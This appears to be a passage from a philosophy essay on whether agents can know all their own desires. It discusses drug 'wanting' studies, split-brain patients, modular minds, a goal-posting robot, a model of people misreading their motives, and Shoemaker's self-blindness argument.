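Marcus thinks this is the typical way of being wrong about a desire of the pleasure kind. He imagines a man who sets out to marry a film star and realises only later that he wanted to marry the girl next door. The man may have imagined life with the film star accurately and been wrong only about how he would feel in it. According to Marcus, people often make such mistakes because they have too little experience. A person who would be happiest writing poetry may spend years on philosophy because he has never tried writing poetry.

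The man need not be hiding his feelings from himself. Marcus contrasts the disappointing dessert, which needs no special explanation, with being wrong about one's own beliefs. If someone honestly denies believing that his old teacher thought him untalented, but does believe it, we need a special explanation, such as a repressed painful memory.

Psychologists disagree about how badly people predict their own enjoyment, partly because the errors in these predictions, called affective forecasts, are hard to measure. Suppose a researcher asks a woman how happy a promotion will make her, and a few months after the promotion asks how happy she is. The first question makes her think about the promotion, while the second makes her think about her life in general. Her answers may differ even if she was right about how the promotion would make her feel, so an apparent forecasting error is not always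 a real one. Even someone who does mispredict their enjoyment may not be mistaken about what they want.

### Which state is the desire?

Suppose one of Lamb and colleagues' volunteers works for the 3.75-milligram dose all week and sincerely says he doesn't want it. Nobody recorded a volunteer saying this, but such a case would matter most for self-omniscience. Whether he is wrong about his desires, or right about them and behaving oddly, depends on what a desire is.

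If a desire is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, he has one. It got him to press the lever thousands of times, and it was specific enough that he stopped when the injection contained only a placebo. He doesn't know that he has this desire, so he is not self-omniscient. He may still be infallible, because he has only missed a desire. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) would presumably agree that he has the desire, since they hold in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that the dopamine reward system implements human desire.

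If a desire is instead the expectation of pleasure, the volunteer's report may well be right. He doesn't expect to enjoy anything about the injection, so he has no desire for it, and the case doesn't count against self-omniscience. His stated preference would also be a better guide to his desires than his revealed preference. But it is then unclear why he keeps pressing.

Marcus gives a reason to hesitate before calling an unnoticed pull a desire. If Issa walked to the freezer without knowing that she wanted ice cream, it would seem to her that some mysterious force had taken over her body. She could not choose means to an end that she didn't know she had. But the cocaine users felt nothing so strange. They believed that they were trying out two buttons, which gave them a good reason for every press, and the "wanting" affected only which button they pressed more often. A hidden pull can evidently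 influence deliberate action without feeling alien, as long as the person has another explanation for what she is doing, so it is reasonable to count the pull as a desire.

Defining desire by pleasure also creates new ways to be wrong about what one wants. The man who married the film star could say "I thought I wanted this, but I didn't" or "I wanted this, and it was a mistake". Marcus prefers the first. He argues that someone wondering whether she wants a strong drink is asking a real question, so there must be an answer that she could get wrong. On his view, she really wants whatever would give her the pleasure she anticipates, and she can't be certain what that is even as she walks to the bar. The man was therefore not infallible, because he wrongly thought he wanted to marry the film star, and not self-omniscient, because he wanted to marry his neighbour without knowing it.

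This standard is extremely high, because even an agent that could inspect all its present states would not be self-omniscient unless it could also predict its reactions to things it had never tried. Something also led the man to court the film star. It seems simpler to say that he wanted to marry her, knew it, and was wrong about whether marrying her would make him happy.

Marcus also recognises a weaker sense of wanting, in which people want whatever the anticipation of pleasure actually moves them to pursue. Someone who wants ice cream in this sense enjoys the thought of eating it, and Issa, awake at night with a craving, doesn't have to infer what she is craving. Self-omniscience is much more plausible for desires like hers, but that is because this sense leaves out the pull of a drug that the person doesn't expect to enjoy.

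A third option is to count a state as a desire only if it has a goal that the person can state. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, Robinson and Berridge distinguish ordinary wanting, which has such a goal, from the "wanting" that cues set off. An addict may sincerely want to quit and still feel drawn to the drug whenever he passes his dealer's street. If only ordinary wanting is a desire, he wants to quit, and the pull of the drug is something else that interferes. If both are desires, he has two that conflict, and he can know about both. Muehlhauser and Helm raise the related possibility that the brain values options in several competing ways, only one of which the person would endorse if he understood them all.

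If only goals that people can state counted as desires, self-omniscience would be almost true by definition. But to stay away from the drug, the addict would still need to know about everything that pulls him towards it, whether or not it counts as a desire. And however desire is defined, participants in the cocaine study who favoured one button but said they had pressed the two equally were wrong about their own choices.

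## The divided brain and the argument from modules

Something in the cocaine users' brains apparently drew their hands towards one button but did not show up in their reports. Split-brain patients are a much clearer case of this kind. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Michael Gazzaniga, Roger Sperry and their colleagues began testing such patients in the 1960s.

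The tests rely on the fact that each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, while in most people only the left hemisphere controls speech. The patient stares at a dot while the experimenter flashes a word or picture to one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move. Anything to the left of the dot therefore goes only to the right hemisphere. If "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient says he saw only "dog". He may draw a fire with his left hand, but he never combines the two words into a hot dog.

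### The shovel and the chicken shed

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known experiment. The experimenter showed a picture of a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. The patient then pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. He chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, for the snow, with his left.

The experimenter asked him why he had picked these cards. Nothing about the snow had reached the half of his brain that controls speech, so an accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know." Instead he replied, "Oh, that's simple," and explained that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributes answers like this to an "interpreter", a process in the left hemisphere that produces explanations for the person's own actions.

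In the stocking study, nobody could show that any particular shopper was wrong about her reasons. In the split-brain experiment, the experimenter could show that the patient was wrong, having chosen the picture that led to the shovel and knowing that the speaking hemisphere had never received it. But the patient was wrong only about why he picked the shovel. The experiment doesn't show that he wanted something without knowing it, or that he believed he wanted something he didn't.

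### Two answers about a job

The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that splitting the brain splits the mind only if each half has its own way of valuing things and setting goals. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga tried to test this in *A Divided Mind* (1977) on a boy they called P.S. He was the only split-brain patient then known whose right hemisphere could answer questions by spelling, though it could not produce speech.

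The experimenter read out a question with the key word missing, such as "If you had your choice, what blank would you pick?", and flashed the missing word to the right hemisphere. P.S. then spelled his answer in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When the word was "job", he spelled "automobile race". But when someone asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, he said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess", as he often had before. He could not name the flashed word on any of these trials, so his left hemisphere apparently didn't know what the question was.

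This looks like an ambition that P.S. could spell but not say. But the evidence is thin, because it is a single answer and he also spelled "car" when the flashed word was "hobby". LeDoux and colleagues also asked him to rate words shown to one hemisphere at a time. In the first session, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later, with a new list and a five-point scale, the two hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of 16 words and differed by only one point on drafting. LeDoux and colleagues present P.S. as evidence of what is possible in a brain rather than what is normal.

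Even if the ambition was real, it counts against self-omniscience only if P.S. was a single agent. LeDoux and colleagues concluded that his right hemisphere had a consciousness of its own. If so, there were two agents in his head, and each may have known all of its own desires. A woman can know all of her own desires without knowing her sister's. If P.S. was one agent, he wanted something he could not mention when asked about it aloud.

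### A centimetre of fibres

Nobody knows whether a split-brain patient is one agent or two. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who disagree about the answer, reviewed the evidence in *Split-Brain* (2020) and concluded that it could not settle the question. Patients behave normally in everyday life and say that they feel unchanged. In the studies so far, wherever something appears in the visual field, they can also report that it appeared and where, in words or with either hand. So a patient who says he saw "nothing" on the left may mean that he saw something he couldn't identify.

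In some experiments the division affects what patients perceive but hardly affects how they respond. Pinto and colleagues tested a patient who did some tasks better when the picture was on the left and others better when it was on the right. It made no difference whether he answered aloud, with his left hand or with his right. *Visual integration across fixation* describes another patient, DDC, who seemed able to compare shapes across the two halves of his visual field when he had to do so deliberately, but not when the comparison was automatic.

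De Haan and colleagues discuss three possible explanations. Information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or the hemispheres may give each other cues, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Two researchers once trained a patient to do something like this openly. They flashed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean higher or lower, until he said the right number. (As de Haan and colleagues point out, he may have known the number all along and merely had trouble saying it.)

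Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the classic division again in three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. The experimenter touched a patient's finger, and the patient indicated the spot on either the same hand or the opposite one. The three patients got 7 out of 8, 26 out of 26 and 3 out of 4 right on the same hand, but only 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3 on the opposite hand.

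One of them, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could locate touches on that hand perfectly. When her right hand failed to arrange coloured blocks into a pattern, she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns. Another of the three, NR, could make the block patterns with either hand. The samples are small, partly because the researchers stopped some tests early to spare the patients frustration.

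A fourth patient, BT, did well on every test, whichever hemispheres it involved. His surgeon had left about one centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports that brain scans also show that a small remnant is enough for the hemispheres to work together. The remnant may need time to take over, since BT had his operation about six years before the tests, and some similar patients still had difficulties within six months of theirs. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that the remnant may have to be above a certain size. Even so, BT's results count against the claim that a narrow connection between two parts of a mind must keep one ignorant of the other.

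### Reading oneself as one reads others

The man with the shovel explained his left hand's choice much as an onlooker would. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that everyone learns about their own attitudes this way, by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other people's minds.

Rimkevičius (2019), in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*, divides the theory into four claims: a single mental faculty attributes attitudes, such as desires and decisions, both to oneself and to others; it receives only sensory information; it has to interpret this information to attribute most kinds of attitude; and it evolved for understanding other people. On this view, a person has extra evidence in her own case, because she can hear her inner speech, see her mental images and feel her stomach tighten. But the words "have another"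 in Katherine's head are still only evidence of what she wants, just as overhearing a friend say them would only be evidence of what the friend wants.

The theory accounts well for the chicken shed case. The mindreading faculty takes the sight of a hand on a shovel and the memory of a chicken claw and produces the most plausible story that connects them. The theory also predicts both kinds of self-opacity. A person will be ignorant of a desire that causes no feeling, image, inner speech or behaviour, because she won't attribute it to herself. If the sensory evidence is misleading, she will attribute the wrong desire to herself. Rimkevičius considers the pattern of such misattributions the theory's most distinctive prediction.

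Critics object that if people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, self-knowledge is too much like knowledge of other people. A woman who decides to leave a party, for example, doesn't seem to learn of her decision by noticing herself picking up her coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two versions of this objection. Shoemaker holds that being rational guarantees access to one's own attitudes without any inference. Moran holds that someone who had to interpret her attitudes would be alienated from them.

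Carruthers replies to the general complaint that his theory is counterintuitive by arguing that people evolved a false impression of knowing their minds directly because it was useful. That would explain why people have this impression if it is false, but it gives no reason to think it is false. The experiments on choosing a home don't settle the matter either, for the same reason they don't count against Lawlor's account.

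Carruthers's theory holds that people use a single faculty to read their own minds and other people's, so a better test would be cases in which a person loses one ability and keeps the other. Some researchers claim that people with schizophrenia can read other minds but not their own, and that autistic people have the opposite pattern. Carruthers rejects both claims.

The split-brain experiments are weaker support for the theory than they seem. They show that people interpret themselves when surgery has removed any better source of information, but people may have a better source the rest of the time. Carruthers can fairly reply that the patients don't seem to notice the difference. His theory is quite convincing for a desire like Katherine's, but less so for a thirsty person's desire for water.

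### The argument in four steps

Carruthers's faculty is a module, a part of a mind that does its own processing and passes only limited results to the other parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea famous in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). One of his examples is an illusion in which two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't make them look equal, because the visual system doesn't use that knowledge. The viewer also gets only the resulting lengths and can't observe how her visual system arrived at them.

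If minds are made of modules, there is a simple argument that they can't be self-omniscient:

1. An agent's desires are spread over several modules.
2. Each module passes on only limited results to the others.
3. A single part of the agent produces all its self-reports.
4. Therefore the reporting part cannot know every desire the agent has.

The first premise is plausible for people. The dopamine system can draw someone towards a drug that she has sincerely resolved to give up. But not every modular mind has its desires spread across its modules. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that planning and forming beliefs were not. A robot could have separate modules for vision, balance and speech, and keep all its goals in one central list. Carruthers and others have since argued that much more of the mind is modular than Fodor believed. The difficulty with P.S. also arises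 here. If the modules are independent enough, they may be separate agents, and then no single agent has all the desires.

"Limited" in the second premise could mean that a module passes on its goal but not its calculations, or that it passes on neither. Only the second kind of limit threatens self-omniscience. Fodor's visual system has the first kind, because it passes on the length of a line but not the calculations behind it. Passing on a goal needn't take much capacity. Ten binary digits can identify any one of a thousand possible goals, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. BT's centimetre of fibres carried enough information for every task in his tests, though none of those tasks was to say what he wanted.

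The third premise is false of P.S., who reported one ambition by speaking and another by spelling. It also conflates reporting a desire with knowing about it. His right hemisphere may well have known about the racing ambition. If the ambition belonged to P.S. because it was in his right hemisphere, it seems arbitrary to deny that the knowledge there was also his. A defender of the argument might reply that knowledge has to be available to the whole agent, and point to the man who saw "hot" and "dog" but could never use the two words together. That requirement is reasonable, but it has to apply to desires too. If an ambition in the right hemisphere can influence only what the left hand spells, it may not be a desire of the whole agent.

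Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The results a module passes on can be limited and still include every goal it has. The reporting part might also observe what the agent does and infer a goal that no module passed on, which counts as knowing the desire if the inference is good enough. For the argument to be valid, the second premise would have to be that at least one module has a desire that the reporting part is neither told about nor able to infer. That premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

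### Why missing information is not enough for error

If this stronger premise is true of some agent, that agent is ignorant of at least one of its desires. But it needn't be wrong about any of them, because a reporting part that lacks information can say so. The man with the shovel could have said, "I don't know why I picked that." He would have known no more about the snow, but he wouldn't have had a false belief about his reasons.

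The false belief came from guessing, and TJ's two mistakes show how easily people guess. Her left hemisphere had no information about the object in her left hand, so she concluded there was nothing to feel. When her right hand failed at the blocks, she couldn't observe the cause and blamed her eyes.

An agent that never guesses will know less about its desires. Suppose it has weak evidence for each of ten desires, and such evidence is right eight times out of ten. If it believes the evidence every time, it can expect to be right about eight desires and wrong about two. If it waits for certainty, it makes no mistakes but has no opinion about any of the ten. Someone who has to plan a life is usually better off guessing, because most of her guesses will be right. The problem is that people often don't notice they are guessing, as the man with the shovel evidently didn't. An agent could mark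 each report about its desires as observed or inferred, and rely less on the inferred ones when it plans.

### A machine that posts its goals

A simple cleaning robot shows that a mind made of modules need not be opaque to itself. One module manages the battery, one cleans the floor and one avoids collisions. Each has exactly one current goal, such as "charge to 90%" or "clean the kitchen", and writes it in a shared register. A fourth module reads the register to answer questions about what the robot wants. It also writes its own goal there, which is to answer correctly.

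The modules still pass on only limited results. The battery module doesn't reveal how it predicts when the charge will run out, and the cleaning module doesn't reveal how it recognises dirt. But the fourth module can list every goal. In the earlier notation, D = K = B for these goals, so the robot is both self-omniscient and infallible about them. (A register of goals is far less than a complete description of the robot, so mathematical limits on self-description don't rule it out.)

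If a module could change its goal before updating the register, the robot would be wrong about that goal until the update. To prevent this, each module stores its goal only in the register and acts only on that entry. The entry is then the goal itself, so it can't be out of date. It changes in discrete steps, and if the fourth module reads the register directly for every answer, the robot also avoids the smoker's problem of believing it still has a desire that has faded.

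One objection is that a robot can be disposed to do things that none of its modules has as a goal. Suppose the battery module keeps the robot near its charger in the hall, while the cleaning module cleans whatever dirt is closest. The robot will keep the hall spotless and let the attic get filthy. If this disposition counts as a desire, the robot wants a spotless hall, and that desire isn't in the register.

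It seems more natural to call the spotless hall a side effect, since the robot would stop favouring the hall if somebody moved the charger. But the counterexample holds even if the robot does desire a spotless hall. If each of the first three modules has three possible goals, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. An engineer could work out what the robot would do in each case, at least if its surroundings were simple enough, and store the results in a table for the fourth module to consult. Being made of modules doesn't prevent this. Some people will also deny that a robot like this knows or wants anything, but that objection doesn't depend on how many parts the robot has.

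### When there is nothing to know

Sometimes an agent can't say what it wants most because there isn't anything it wants most. Suppose three modules rank three options, and the agent always chooses between two options by majority:

- The first module prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

The first and third modules prefer A to B, so the agent chooses A over B. The first and second prefer B to C, so it chooses B over C. The second and third prefer C to A, so it chooses C over A. Each module has a consistent ranking, but the agent's preferences form a cycle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered the same problem in elections.

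If the agent compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the order of comparison decides the result. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the option left until last always wins. For example, if the agent starts with A and B, it keeps A, which then loses to C.

Now suppose all three modules post their rankings, so that the reporting part knows them fully. It still can't name the agent's favourite option, because there isn't one. This indeterminacy is compatible with self-omniscience. The agent has three preferences between pairs of options, and it can know all three and also know that it has no favourite. It is mistaken only if it believes that it wants one option most.

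To an observer, indeterminacy can look a lot like self-opacity. If the agent picks C on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same three options, the observer might think it is hiding its true favourite from itself. Someone who knew everything about the agent's modules could tell the two apart, because they would either find the hidden favourite or see why the agent's circular preferences leave it without one.

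The answer also depends on how the modules' preferences combine. If the agent gave two points to each module's first choice and one to its second, all three options would tie with three points. If the preferences also differed in strength, and the option with the highest total strength won, there could be a definite favourite that the agent might not know.

People may face the same uncertainty about themselves. If Katherine still has no answer after months of reflection, she may have overlooked a desire, or she may have conflicting inclinations that don't amount to a desire. P.S. as a whole might also have had no favourite career, if each hemisphere had a different one and neither could override the other.

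### Which kind of inevitability is left

The cleaning robot shows that self-opacity is not logically necessary in a mind made of modules. A more modest claim is that avoiding it would take more resources than large minds have. Posting the goals themselves takes only 1,000 binary digits for a hundred modules with a thousand possible goals each, which is less than a short paragraph of text. Working out what those goals lead to in combination takes much more computation, because a hundred modules form 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ possible groups, any of which might produce behaviour that nobody would predict from the separate goals.

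If such combined tendencies count as desires, no large agent could store a complete table of them, and it would have to work them out as they became relevant. The agent would then very likely be ignorant of some of its desires, though this isn't certain, because most of the groups might produce nothing new. This limit on storage doesn't make error inevitable, since an agent can always answer that it hasn't worked something out.

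The case that some desires must remain unknown to the agent is strongest for human brains. If Carruthers is right, people know their own desires through a faculty that evolved for understanding others, and they have to infer those desires from sensory information. Even if he is wrong, the addict's dopamine system, the split-brain patient's invented explanation about the chicken shed and the swapped photographs all suggest that people have no complete record of what they want and often fill the gaps without noticing. These limits come from how human brains evolved, and an artificial agent need not be designed with them. But an agent can keep such a record only if its goals are separate items that a module can add to it, and the goals of a trained neural network may not exist in that form.

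## A decision-maker that misreads its own motives

An agent can be wrong about what it wants even if it isn't divided into modules. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024) model a person who reasons correctly from his evidence and remembers everything he has done, but never finds out why he does it. They ask what such a person concludes when he keeps behaving in ways he didn't expect. For instance, a smoker who smokes more than he meant to may decide that cigarettes help him concentrate.

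### Remembering the action and forgetting the reason

The person in the model makes the same kind of decision over and over. The right choice depends partly on a fixed fact that he doesn't know, such as how much he enjoys smoking in general, which Heidhues and colleagues call the fundamental and write as Θ. In each period t he observes a signal

sₜ = Θ + εₜ

where εₜ is random noise that averages zero. He then does whatever best serves his true motives, given the signal and his current beliefs about Θ.

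He later remembers what he did but not the signal that led him to do it. He also wrongly believes that he has been acting on the motives he would like to have, and nothing that happens changes his mind about this. Otherwise he is rational. His initial beliefs about Θ are accurate, and he revises them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

He tries to learn about Θ by self-interpretation, looking back at each action and inferring what signal prompted it. He goes wrong only because he both forgets the signals and misunderstands his motives. If he knew his motives, he could reconstruct every forgotten signal correctly. He would also learn Θ if he remembered the signals, even while misunderstanding his motives.

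Heidhues and colleagues show that the long-run results don't depend on the forgetting, which may sound artificial. The results are the same if the decision-maker never had access to the signal and only felt an urge to act. That version resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of the stocking shoppers.

### How the estimate reaches 12

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what happens. A student decides each month how many hours to spend at parties. The parties are good enough on average to deserve 10 hours, so Θ = 10, though she doesn't know this. She has a noisy signal s of how good this month's parties will be and a running estimate m of how good parties are in general. The hours she spends are

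a = ½s + ½m + 1

The extra hour comes from a taste for immediate fun that she doesn't acknowledge. She believes her formula is a = ½s + ½m.

By the end of the month she has forgotten s, but she remembers a and m. She solves the formula she believes in for the missing signal and gets 2a − m. Putting in what she really did gives

2(½s + ½m + 1) − m = s + 2

Because the signal counts for only half of her decision, it would take a signal two points higher to explain one more hour. Every signal she reconstructs is therefore two points too high. The real signals average 10, so the reconstructed ones average 12, and over the months her estimate settles at 12. She then averages ½ × 10 + ½ × 12 + 1 = 12 hours.

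A student who knew she had the same taste would subtract the extra hour before interpreting her behaviour. Her estimate would settle at 10, and she would average 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 hours. One of the first student's two excess hours comes from her taste, and the other comes from the false belief she formed to explain it.

Her error grows because her estimate affects what she does next. Suppose she starts with the correct estimate of 10. She expects to average 10 hours but averages 11, so she decides that parties must be better than she thought. At an estimate of 11, she expects 11 hours but averages 5 + 5.5 + 1 = 11.5. Part of this increase comes from the higher estimate itself, but she takes all of it as further evidence that parties are good. Each rise in the estimate adds only half as much to her hours, so the increases shrink and the estimate settles at 12, where she expects 12 hours and averages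 12.

Heidhues and colleagues call this resting point a self-observation equilibrium. It is a belief that gives the agent no reason to change it, so long as he both acts on it and uses it to explain his past actions. They prove that one always exists and that, if there are only finitely many, his beliefs almost certainly converge to one of them. (The proof needs some technical assumptions, for example that his misreading of the signals never grows without limit.)

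How far the estimate drifts depends on how much the agent relies on it. If the estimate has weight l in the decision, the signal has weight 1 − l and the hidden taste adds b, the estimate settles at

Θ + b / (1 − l)

With l = ½ and b = 1, this is 12. If the student gave her estimate a weight of 0.9, the estimate would settle at 20, and she would spend 20 hours a month at parties. A self-aware student would still average 11.

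### Accurate predictions from a false self-image

In the paper's main application, the hidden motive is present bias, a tendency to underweight the future. The agent multiplies future harms by a factor β but believes the factor is larger. If each hour of partying does 5 units of future harm, and the student weights that harm at 0.7 while thinking she weights it at 0.9, the difference is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the extra 1 in her formula. She underestimates her preference for fun now and overestimates her concern for the future.

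Her false self-image makes her behave less like the person she thinks she is. She would approve of 10 hours, and 12 is further from that than 11. Twelve is also more than her real taste justifies, so she parties too much even by the standards of someone who wants fun now. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the misunderstanding always backfires in this way when the signal and the fundamental push the action in the same direction, as they do here. When an agent acts differently from how he expects, he has to explain why, and his explanation pushes him further in the same direction.

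When the signal and the fundamental push in opposite directions, the mistake can be harmless or even useful. Suppose a worker keeps putting off a task. A busy day is a reason to do less of it now, but if he is usually busy, he has reason to do more now because later will be no better. If he blames his delays on usually being very busy, an ordinary day will seem unusually quiet to him, and he will get on with the work. His two errors may cancel exactly. Heidhues and colleagues only conjecture this, and they expect the outcome to depend heavily on the details.

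Once the student's estimate has settled, she predicts her own behaviour correctly on average. Researchers often test whether people understand their own impatience by asking them to predict what they will do, and she would pass. Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". Her misunderstanding shows only when circumstances change. They give the example of a smoker working on a stressful project, who correctly expects to keep smoking heavily until it ends. He overestimates how strongly he will respond to the better reasons for stopping afterwards, so he wrongly expects to cut down a lot. Similarly, a dieter may learn that the cravings on his current diet are too strong and still believe that the next diet will work.

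### Payday loans and cigarettes

Heidhues and colleagues argue, without running an experiment of their own, that their model explains some existing findings better than the alternatives do. The most detailed finding comes from a study by Hunt Allcott and others of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Allcott and colleagues estimated from behaviour that inexperienced borrowers gave the future a weight of 0.73, while the borrowers believed they gave it 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86.

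If experience had taught people about their impatience, the belief should have fallen towards 0.73. If the model of misread motives is right, the estimate should instead have risen towards 0.92. Borrowers would have become better at predicting themselves without becoming more patient, and a researcher who trusted their predictions would overestimate their patience. The figure of 0.86 is closer to 0.92, which moderately favours the model. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers may have understood their impatience all along and only had to learn how painful repayment is. But even experienced borrowers overestimated how much they would respond to a payment for borrowing less, as the model predicts.

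Surveys of smokers also fit the model. Smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to say that smoking helps them relax or concentrate, and they tend to think that its health risks don't apply to them or that other activities are just as dangerous. This is unsurprising, since people who think well of smoking are more likely to smoke. But people who hold one kind of belief also tend to hold the other, which is odd because whether cigarettes aid concentration has nothing to do with how dangerous other activities are. They might hold both because both excuse smoking.

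The model also implies that health warnings wear off. A smoker who hears bad news cuts down, but by less than he expected, so he concludes that he must get more out of smoking than he thought, and he gradually smokes more again. Heidhues and colleagues found no direct test of this. They point instead to two estimates of the monetary value smokers place on their own lives. The first, based on how much smokers cut down after learning of the dangers, was between $0.46 million and $2.44 million. The second, based on the extra pay they required for dangerous jobs, was $7.32 million. Excuses for smoking could explain the gap, but so could many differences between the two studies, which were published 24 years apart.

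Heidhues and colleagues sketch how the model could apply to motives other than impatience. A financial adviser who lies to a client for a commission, but thinks of himself as honest, may come to believe that the product is good and then put his own savings into it. An employer who believes in equality but acts on an unnoticed prejudice may explain his hiring decisions by concluding that the rejected group is less deserving, which makes him discriminate more. On this account, making the employer aware of his prejudice could improve his behaviour even if the prejudice remained.

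Heidhues and colleagues assume that people are wrong about their motives and stay wrong, though they acknowledge that real people sometimes revise such beliefs. Their model explains why years of experience may not correct the mistake and why a person may see no sign of it, but not where the mistake comes from.

### What behaviour leaves open

The student's stubbornness is not her only obstacle. Suppose she becomes willing to believe that she has a hidden taste b of any size. Each month her records give her 2a − m, which equals s + 2b. However long she keeps them, all she can learn from the average is that

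Θ + 2b = 12

Her records are perfectly consistent with excellent parties and no hidden taste (Θ = 12, b = 0), with the truth (Θ = 10, b = 1), and with duller parties and a stronger taste (Θ = 8, b = 2). Her initial beliefs about parties might make one of these more plausible than another, but more months of the same records won't. With a diary of the signals, she could find her hidden taste from a single month by subtracting ½s + ½m from her hours, which leaves the extra 1.

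Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe an agent by a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. Even an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation can't work out the reward function, because any reward function will fit the behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

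Suppose a woman always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. She may want tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may want coffee and have a planner that always picks the worst option. Or she may want nothing and have a planner that picks tea regardless of the reward. All three accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her make the same choice again could not show which one is right.

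Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two accounts, silly as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, the account in which the agent wants nothing and acts by habit takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, which cancel out, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

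The account that most people would find sensible is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and how that strength varies. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but don't prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent one in which the sensible account was the shortest.

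People nevertheless judge one another's desires all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make, and that people can't have learned these "normative assumptions" from behaviour alone. For instance, someone who sees a chess player lose normally assumes that the player wanted to win and made a mistake.

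The same limit applies to an agent that learns about itself only by watching what it does. It must start with an assumption about how its behaviour relates to its desires, and the student's assumption is false. People can usually draw on other evidence too, such as feelings and inner speech, but in choice blindness experiments many still accepted a swapped choice as evidence of their preferences. The theorem doesn't rule out learning an agent's goals from what happens inside it. The student's diary is evidence of this kind, because it records something her behaviour doesn't reveal. But inner evidence also needs interpreting, as Katherine's envy did.

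### George, who cannot look inside

Shoemaker would deny that a rational person could be able to learn what she wants only by observing herself. He argues against the idea of an inner monitor. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains that if self-knowledge is like perception, mental states can exist without their owner knowing about them. A person could then lack the inner sense altogether, as a blind person lacks sight. *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017) notes that Shoemaker calls this condition self-blindness. A self-blind person is as rational as anyone else and understands what beliefs and desires are, but can discover her own only in the way other people could, for example by watching her behaviour.

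Shoemaker imagines a self-blind man called George in order to argue that self-blindness is impossible. *Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) sets out the argument step by step. George is rational, so he will notice that something is wrong with asserting a thing while denying that he believes it, and he will avoid giving himself away by saying things like "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining." He will also realise that he should answer "Do you believe it's raining?" the same way as "Is it raining?" If he keeps this up, nothing he says or does will distinguish him from a person with ordinary self-knowledge. For all anyone could tell, everybody might be self-blind. Shoemaker thinks this absurd and concludes that George must know his own beliefs.

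Byrne and Paul doubt that George could keep it up. Suppose the cat comes in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George notices that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. His evidence about the weather suggests that it is raining, but his evidence about himself suggests that he doesn't believe it is. Shoemaker replies that George's evidence about himself should include having seen the wet cat, and that anyone with that evidence would believe it is raining. But to have this evidence, George must believe that the cat is wet, so Shoemaker's reply relies on George knowing what he believes, which a self-blind person doesn't know without further investigation.

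Byrne and Paul ask why George, even if he never slips up, isn't simply faking self-knowledge. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues so successfully that they often don't realise they have it, and nobody concludes that they see colours normally. The student at her equilibrium strengthens this objection, because she predicts her own behaviour as well as a self-aware person would, without intending to deceive anyone, and is still wrong about her motives. But unlike George, who is supposed to pass every test, she would behave differently from a self-aware person if her incentives changed.

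*Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) raises a different objection, that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George's clever answers might show that he knows what he believes without showing that he knows it by introspection.

The argument is also weaker for desires than for beliefs, because George can report his beliefs by considering the world but has no equally reliable method for reporting his desires. If he reported wanting whatever he judged valuable, he would sometimes be wrong, as Ashwell would be about having children.

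Shoemaker also argues, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), that rational people revise their attitudes when they find them inconsistent, and that doing this rationally requires knowing what those attitudes are. One objection is that the revision could happen automatically, without the person knowing about it. A defender of Shoemaker can reply that people also take deliberate steps to resolve an inconsistency, such as running another experiment, and that these steps make sense only if they know their attitudes conflict.

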